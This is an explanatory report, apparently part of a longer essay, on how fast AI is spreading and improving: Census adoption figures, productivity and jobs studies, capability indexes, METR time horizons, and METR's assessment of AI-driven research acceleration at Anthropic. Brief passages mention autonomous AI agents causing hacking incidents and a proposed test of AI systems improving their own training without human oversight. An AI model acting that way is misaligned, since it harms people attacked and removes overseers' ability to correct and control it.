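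### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the question's wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing, accounts and hiring. Since October 2026, because of a presidential order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

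| Two weeks ending | Question | Share of firms with employees |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | The same, with "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% |
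| 1 November 2026 | The same, with "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The first two figures come from Esposito and Zhang, and the rest from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census data. The new name seems to have made little difference, but the November 2025 change raised measured adoption by about seven percentage points within weeks. Joining the two series therefore creates a false surge in adoption.

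On the second wording alone, the share of firms using AI grew by 7.3 percentage points in less than eleven months. If every firm will eventually use AI, a logistic curve through the figures for 16 November 2025 and 4 October 2026 reaches half of firms at about the end of 2028. If only 40% ever will, a curve through the same two figures never reaches half. Adoption has not slowed so far. The share rose 2.2 points in the 24 weeks to early May and 5.1 points in the next 22 weeks.

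Firms' plans have predicted their use of AI six months later fairly well. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with this. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to be using AI six months later. The actual share from June to November ran from 20.6% to 25%, ending slightly above what firms had expected.

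Counting firms gives small and large ones equal weight, which understates the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

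Other surveys of firms give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI. Firm size can't explain the whole difference from the Census figures, because even the largest American firms report much less use to the bureau. The bureau's two-week limit probably excludes some occasional users, and whoever fills in its form may not know whether colleagues use AI.

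Many workers use AI even though their employer hasn't adopted it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the European Union. In the EU, 65% said they used AI, but only 19% said their organisation had formally adopted it. Workers in this position have no one redesigning their work around AI, so they can usually only finish their existing tasks sooner.

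### How much people use it

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures, collected in HatchWorks' *Generative AI Statistics*. About 50 million of them were paying. A weekly user may have asked only one question that week, so the totals are weak evidence of how much people depend on the service.

Surveys of workers and students show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. Gallup's February 2026 poll found that half of American workers used AI in their jobs (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026), but only 13% used it every day. In Contractor and Reyes's survey, just over a tenth of students used it daily or almost daily, and nearly a quarter used it only a few times a semester.

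Hours are a better measure of reliance than users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three results from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey for the second quarter of 2026:

- 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024.
- It assisted 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1%.
- Workers said it saved them 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6%. That is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

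Dividing the second figure by the first shows that people who had used AI in the past week used it for about a sixth of their hours. This share has risen only slightly, from 14.5% to 16%, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from additional users. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI less, averaging 1.5 hours a week.

Use is also spread thinly across different kinds of work. AI has reached most occupations but become the usual method for very few tasks. The share of workers using it is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and for over 40% of job tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). That share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks.

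Small firms give similar answers. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 American business owners in August 2026, 86% were using AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The owners had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so the 86% is probably far too high for small firms in general. Other small firms have likely integrated AI even less.

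### Productivity and output

Most people who use AI think it makes them more productive. In Esnaashari and colleagues' survey, 79% of users thought so. But nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

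Both answers could be accurate. Someone who saves an hour may spend it writing a longer report, checking the AI's work or taking a break, none of which raises the firm's output. The savings are also still small. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* shows they rose from 1.6% of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If workers had turned all the extra time into output, productivity would have grown by about half a percentage point more over the year. This is a little less than the 0.68 points a year that Crafts attributed to information technology in 1974–90, when economists were asking why computers had no visible effect.

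People are also poor judges of the time they save. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is no longer a good guide to their effect on programming, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

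Software is a useful case because it leaves a record at every stage of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and these steps limit output when code becomes faster to write. Some of the extra software may also be of little use.

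Evidence for whole industries is more encouraging but less direct. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector, and forecast that they would strengthen during the year, especially in finance and high-skill services. The same article reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of $412 billion in 2025, equal to 1.31% of American GDP. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP when companies build them, whether or not using AI later raises output, so a rise in GDP during a building boom is weak evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

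### Jobs

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested whether using AI at work changed pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, such as software development, teaching and journalism, and linked the answers to official records. Two years after adoption, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. According to Esposito and Zhang's summary, the estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of more than 2%.

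Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records covering millions of workers and found a different result for young people. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work instead of helping someone do it. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% and found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

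The two studies are compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison follows people who already had jobs, so it would mostly miss graduates whom nobody hired. A firm that expects to need fewer junior staff can advertise fewer posts without changing anything for its existing employees. Denmark and the United States also differ in many ways, and the Danish data end earlier.

It is harder to be sure that AI caused the American decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back around when ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for this by comparing occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's jobs equally. But a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

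Esposito and Zhang looked for industry-wide effects in government data on 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that were already open in late 2022 lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment on average, but new workplaces added more jobs than that. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 percentage points more than average. The standard error is 1.9, so the true difference could easily be zero.

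In their model, a real effect could be this hard to see if AI spreads gradually. If a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency reached firms all at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6% almost immediately, and nothing like that has happened. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would never be more than 0.23% below their normal path, because new products would create work while old tasks needed less of it. Payroll data cannot distinguish a fall that small from no fall. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the data are evidence against the idea that AI has already displaced workers suddenly and on a large scale.

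AI may also be increasing the number of new firms. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that compare industries by how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a business. In the industries where AI could help most, the number of new firms rose after ChatGPT's release, by more than 10% in one study and about 20% in the other. Many of these firms are small, and the increase has not yet appeared in payrolls.

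How soon AI has an effect therefore depends on the outcome measured. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about young workers, AI measurably affected hiring within three years of ChatGPT's release, far sooner than electricity or the computer raised output. Almost four years have passed without a clear effect on national output, but that is still short compared with the 38 years electricity took.

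### AI as normal technology

The most influential case for expecting a long wait comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four things that people often run together:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use.
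- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows.

These can move at very different speeds. A laboratory may release a much better model every few months, while companies take years to build dependable products on each one and hospitals take longer still to change how they treat patients. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan points to a "big gap between models and products" and says testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. A model can pass a law exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because exams cover only the parts of the job that are easy to test.

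Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations, regulators and the need for safety all limit how fast AI spreads, and that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, its use lags decades behind what the technology can do. One of their examples is a program Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. After such an experience, a hospital will test the next program slowly, however good it is. Organisations also slow the spread because managers have to redesign jobs and retrain staff before they get the full benefit, much as factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor.

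They also reject the claim that AI is spreading unusually fast. Buying a computer in the early 1980s was a serious commitment, unlike opening a chatbot, so they think Bick, Blandin and Deming's comparison equates light use of AI with heavy use of computers. Later figures partly support them, because AI still assists only 6.3% of work hours. But nobody recorded how many hours workers spent on computers in 1984, so it isn't certain that early computer users relied on computers more than AI users rely on AI.

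One can accept this view of diffusion and still expect very capable AI soon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call people who hold both opinions "economic skeptics". A 2023 survey of AI researchers provides slight evidence of the same combination. The median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, since researchers gave different answers to closely related questions, so it is not a reliable estimate of how long diffusion would take.

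### The case for faster diffusion

Appel and colleagues give the standard explanation for AI's fast spread, which is that it works on existing devices and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity needed new wiring and new factories. A company can give its whole staff access to AI in an afternoon, and they all get an improved model as soon as the developer releases it, whereas someone who bought a motor in 1900 had to buy another to get a better one.

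This reply is more convincing about adoption than about reorganisation. A hospital's computers can run a diagnostic program tomorrow, but someone still has to decide who is responsible when it is wrong. Appel and colleagues found evidence of this difficulty in their data. Businesses that use Anthropic's models for complex work have to give them a lot of information about the task, and according to the report, some firms may need costly changes to their data and organisation before they can do so.

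The economist Anton Korinek has suggested that AI could speed up its own diffusion, an idea Appel and colleagues mention in a note. In the past, firms depended on skilled workers to find out how to use a new technology in a new setting. If AI can do that job, it could connect itself to a firm's old software, write the instructions and train the staff. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this, and people had to redesign factories to use electric motors, for example.

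AI already does some of this work, since connecting two computer systems mostly means writing code. Appel and colleagues report that when businesses used Claude through its programming interface, which lets a firm build the model into its own software, 77% of that use involved handing tasks over to Claude instead of working through them with it. But managers may still reject a good plan for reorganising their firm, and regulators may still refuse to approve it. Korinek's argument therefore applies best to offices and software companies and least to medicine, law and public administration, where getting permission is more often the obstacle than knowing what to do.

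### Data that would decide between them

The share of work hours that AI assists, especially hours per user, is a better test of the disagreement than the number of users, which both sides expect to rise. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that share should grow slowly, and mostly on tasks where mistakes do little harm. If AI is speeding up its own integration, hours per user should climb much faster than the 14.5% to 16% of the past two years, and each new generation of models should become part of firms' routine work sooner than the last. Nobody yet publishes regular data on how long that takes, though AI developers could produce it from their own records.

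In the Census survey, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance were using AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all firms. The higher rate is only weak evidence against the idea that safety slows diffusion, because the question covers any business function, and a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters counts as much as one that uses it to read scans. Separate figures for diagnosis and paperwork would test the idea directly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI use in diagnosis should be far behind its use in paperwork, and the gap should close slowly. If integration is faster than they argue, the gap should be narrow.

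Outages would show how far firms rely on AI. The large AI services sometimes fail for a few hours, and a researcher could compare what firms produced during those hours with what they produced on an ordinary day. If output hardly changes, people are using AI as a convenience. If customer service or software development stops, firms have reorganised around AI, even if their managers say otherwise in surveys.

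The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the three years to about early 2029, which can be tested. The best test would compare firms that were similar before they adopted AI, since more productive firms adopt it sooner and would look better anyway. If adopters gained several times more than 1.4%, that would be hard to reconcile with AI taking decades to spread. If nine in ten executives still report no effect in 2029, AI will have taken longer to change firms than to reach them, as electricity did.

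## Checking whether AI's abilities jumped or grew steadily

Firms could take decades to reorganise around AI even if the systems were improving faster than any earlier technology. So the claim that AI breaks with history also depends on what the systems can do and how quickly that has changed. On the broadest public measure, AI's abilities have never jumped as explosive power did with the atomic bomb. But they have improved nearly twice as fast since 2024 as in the years before, and progress in one company's unreleased models appears to have sped up again since October 2025.

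A jump is different from an acceleration. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats continuity and speed as separate questions, because progress can be fast but smooth, or slow with surprises. Suppose a measure stands at 30 and has been rising by 10 points a year. If it reaches 80 a year later and then returns to its old rate, it has jumped. If it instead rises by 30 points a year from now on, it has accelerated. Both paths reach 90 after two years, but after five years the first is at 120 and the second is at 180.

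A technology can also change society without a sudden jump in its abilities. The capacity of telecommunications, measured by how much information a link carries and how far, grew from the telegraph in 1840 to fibre optics in 2015 without a single ten-year jump.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

That result comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. Its staff wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for judging whether AI will. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, looked for measures with usable historical data, and worked out how fast each measure had been rising before each new data point. They usually assumed that the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve. For a straight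 line, the size of a jump in years is

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In one example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new development takes it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is equivalent to 95 years of progress. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

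AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals a hundred. Sparse or noisy data can make a jump look big by chance, so AI Impacts calls a jump robust only if a researcher also judged that the point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. The staff picked trends that somebody expected to contain a jump, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

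| Development | Measure | Jump, in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |
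| Penicillin, 1940s | American deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | Under 10 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in recognising images | Under 10 |

Nuclear weapons show how such a large figure comes about. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, a fourfold gain. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, or 2,250 times as strong as the best earlier explosive. That increase equals about 5.6 successive fourfold gains, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts, using fuller data, gets about 7,000 years. Scientists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and governments spent heavily on it. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could start with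 a weak version and improve it.

Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then improved steadily without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. By the time one could fly the whole way, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI could produce similar jumps. A system that gradually makes fewer mistakes may be useless for a job until its work no longer needs checking, and then quickly take over much of the job.

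The size of a jump depends heavily on the choice of measure. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages under about 1,400 words. The size also depends on the assumed trend. If naval ships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve, as their sizes suggest, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look small in fields that already move fast. If explosives had been getting four times stronger every year, the atomic bomb would have been a jump of less than six years. The lack of a ten-year jump in AI is therefore weaker evidence of ordinary progress than it would be in shipbuilding.

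Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, even a modest jump is a reason to look for faster growth afterwards.

### The largest step on Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most useful series for applying this test to AI. A single benchmark, or standard test, soon becomes uninformative because the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, so readers can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores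 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

The clearest candidate for a jump came in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set a record of 130.0 on 20 June. Twelve weeks later, on 12 September, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, and the record rose 5.9 points to 135.9.

Epoch AI puts the average rate before April 2024 at about 8 points a year. At that rate, 5.9 points would take 0.74 years, so the jump is about half a year. Progress had been slower just before the jump, at about 2.6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. At that rate, 5.9 points would take 2.3 years, so the jump is about two years. In a later edition of Epoch AI's data, the September record is 136.6, which changes the two estimates of the jump to 0.6 and 2.3 years.

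At 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would have been a rise of about 82 points in those 12 weeks, four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. No model has produced a rise close to that size.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, also looked like a jump to many people. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it.

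All these figures depend on the assumption that a point on the index means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The intervals depend on the designers' modelling choices, and stretching part of the scale would change the size of a jump there, although it would take a great deal of stretching to turn half a year into ten years.

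### Faster growth since 2024

The same index gives much stronger evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. At about that time, companies began to build reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate could be wrong.

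Forecasters also need to know whether AI sped up once or is still speeding up. Epoch AI tested this by fitting several curves, including a hyperbola of the kind Korotayev fitted to milestones, to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best.

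A single change from a slower straight line to a faster one suggests that a new method raised the pace of progress, which then stayed steady. It gives no reason to expect another rise unless someone finds another method or AI systems start to speed up AI development. But Epoch's series covers only a few years, and over so short a period two straight lines can fit a gradual acceleration quite well.

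### METR's task horizons

METR, the organisation whose trial found programmers misjudging how much time AI saved them, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a person a second to research problems that take an expert eight hours. METR measured each task's difficulty by how long human experts took to do it. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

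| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months. In a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and 8-fold if it doubles every four. Epoch analyzed the same data and found a smaller acceleration, of 40% from October 2024, so the estimated speed-up depends on the dates and method used.

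None of these rises was a ten-year jump either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and Opus 4.6's horizon in February was a little more than double that. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, that is a jump of only about half a year.

METR's tasks can no longer measure the strongest models well. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but METR still regards any horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, its horizon is at least as long as the longest task, but the results can't show how much longer. The horizon series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed after the spring of 2026.

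An AI with a horizon of 16 hours fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, so someone who hands over two days of work can't count on getting it back finished. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter. Metavert argues that this figure is more useful to a manager deciding what can go unchecked. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, which makes them easier for AI than work where people disagree about what a good result is.

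### A score that went from 0.5% to 63% in under six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by trying things out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, when the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Scores like these make steady progress look sudden because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model far too weak for a test keeps scoring close to zero as it improves, until it is good enough to solve the typical problem. A graph of its score against its ability has the same S-shape as a graph of adoption over time.

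We can undo most of this effect by converting scores to log odds, the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. On this scale, going from 50% to 73% is one step, as is going from 73% to 88%. A model that gains two steps every two months would score as follows.

| Month | Log odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% |

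Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the score would think that almost nothing happened for two months and that a breakthrough came between months 4 and 6.

The real ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern closely. In log odds they are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of about 1.1 a month in the four months to July and 1.0 a month in the six weeks after that. The raw scores seem to accelerate sharply because they rose 30 points in the first period and 32 in the second, which was much shorter. Three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish a trend, and the conversion assumes that the score behaves like a chance of success, but the results show no sign of a jump between July and September. Even with the raw scores, AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of only about three months in September.

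The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain since July. A series of scores that switched from the first set-up to the second would show a jump in ability even though the model had not changed.

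### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems make AI research faster, their abilities could keep accelerating. Forecasts of explosive growth rely on this feedback. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

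These figures show how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the research goes. A company could automate four-fifths of its coding and still wait for the same experiments to finish. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speedup from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple model where coding has a weight of one third in research, eight times the code does double the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one tenth, output would rise by only 23%. The estimate also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before AI wrote most of the code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

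In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had not improved on tests based on the company's real research tasks. The public record on Epoch's index gives him some support. It had been rising along the same straight line since September 2024, but new models should have been pulling above that line if AI were greatly speeding up research.

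The strongest evidence on the other side comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made roughly two years of progress in one, but this was an acceleration rather than a jump because the extra progress built up over the twelve months.

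The unreleased models probably explain much of the difference from the public record. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that abilities jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace didn't otherwise change. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's models may also do better on the tests Anthropic selected than on Epoch's.

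METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, hiring or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that these don't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have reached 1.2. AI would then be making research 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation with METR's low and high figures gives 1.2 and 2.1 times.

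There are good reasons for caution about all of this:

- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes could help other companies go faster.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports from METR's own list of limitations. Either would exaggerate the speed-up.
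- Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these informal polls very little weight, and if they were right about research as a whole, the index should have risen far faster than it did.
- Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it had an interest in looking fast. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but does accept access and computing credits from AI companies.

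Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, is a close judgement. Anthropic's August risk report said that its models had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had by July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. A speed-up of about 1.7 times would fit this disagreement well.

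Even a true doubling doesn't necessarily lead to another. In a July 2026 note that METR published, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham distinguish AI speeding up research from feedback strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its latest view.

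### AI as a cultural technology

"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", a 2025 essay in *Science* by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, argues that asking how fast AI is becoming intelligent starts from a mistake about what AI is. They compare large models to writing and print. In their view, a large model is a new way for people to use what other people have already learned, and it is misleading to treat it as an independent mind in the making. They also compare large models to markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a government file reduces a complicated life to a few categories that an official can act on. A language model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing into something that answers questions.

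If they are right, AI belongs in the series with writing and print, which is one premise of the argument that revolutions are coming faster and faster. But a cultural technology could spread in five years or five hundred, so their view is little help in judging speed.

The main objection is that recent AI systems can act, whereas a book has no effect until someone reads it. Autonomous AI agents caused several hacking incidents in 2026, and Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Reasoning models also learn partly by attempting problems and getting feedback on whether their answers are right. They can therefore do more than imitate or summarise what people wrote, which was largely all the models of 2022 could do.

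The ability to act does not by itself put AI in a different category from markets, bureaucracies and print. A bureaucracy can take away someone's house, and a market can ruin a town without anyone deciding to. Much new knowledge also comes from combining old ideas, which is how Bellina and colleagues model invention, so a new proof by an AI might still be a rearrangement of what mathematicians had already written. But people do the buying, judging and signing in markets and bureaucracies. Print helped printers improve the press by letting them read about each other's methods, but they still had to make the improvements themselves. The comparison would fail if AI systems could keep improving AI without people.

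*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for whether AI is breaking with history. One requires AI systems to substantially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. METR's evidence shows substantial improvement but not improvement without oversight, since Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

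Another of Makrehchi's tests is whether simple trends still predict performance. Epoch's straight line has predicted it for public models since late 2024, but forecasts of the speed-up inside the laboratories did worse. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. His range overlaps with the bottom of METR's, so he could still be right, but METR's central estimate is well above his range.

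## Deciding how much past revolutions count in a forecast

Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise output, while the recent trend inside one AI company points to very fast change. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the trend in AI research, is what psychologists call the inside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. This is also called reference-class forecasting, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster chooses as comparable.

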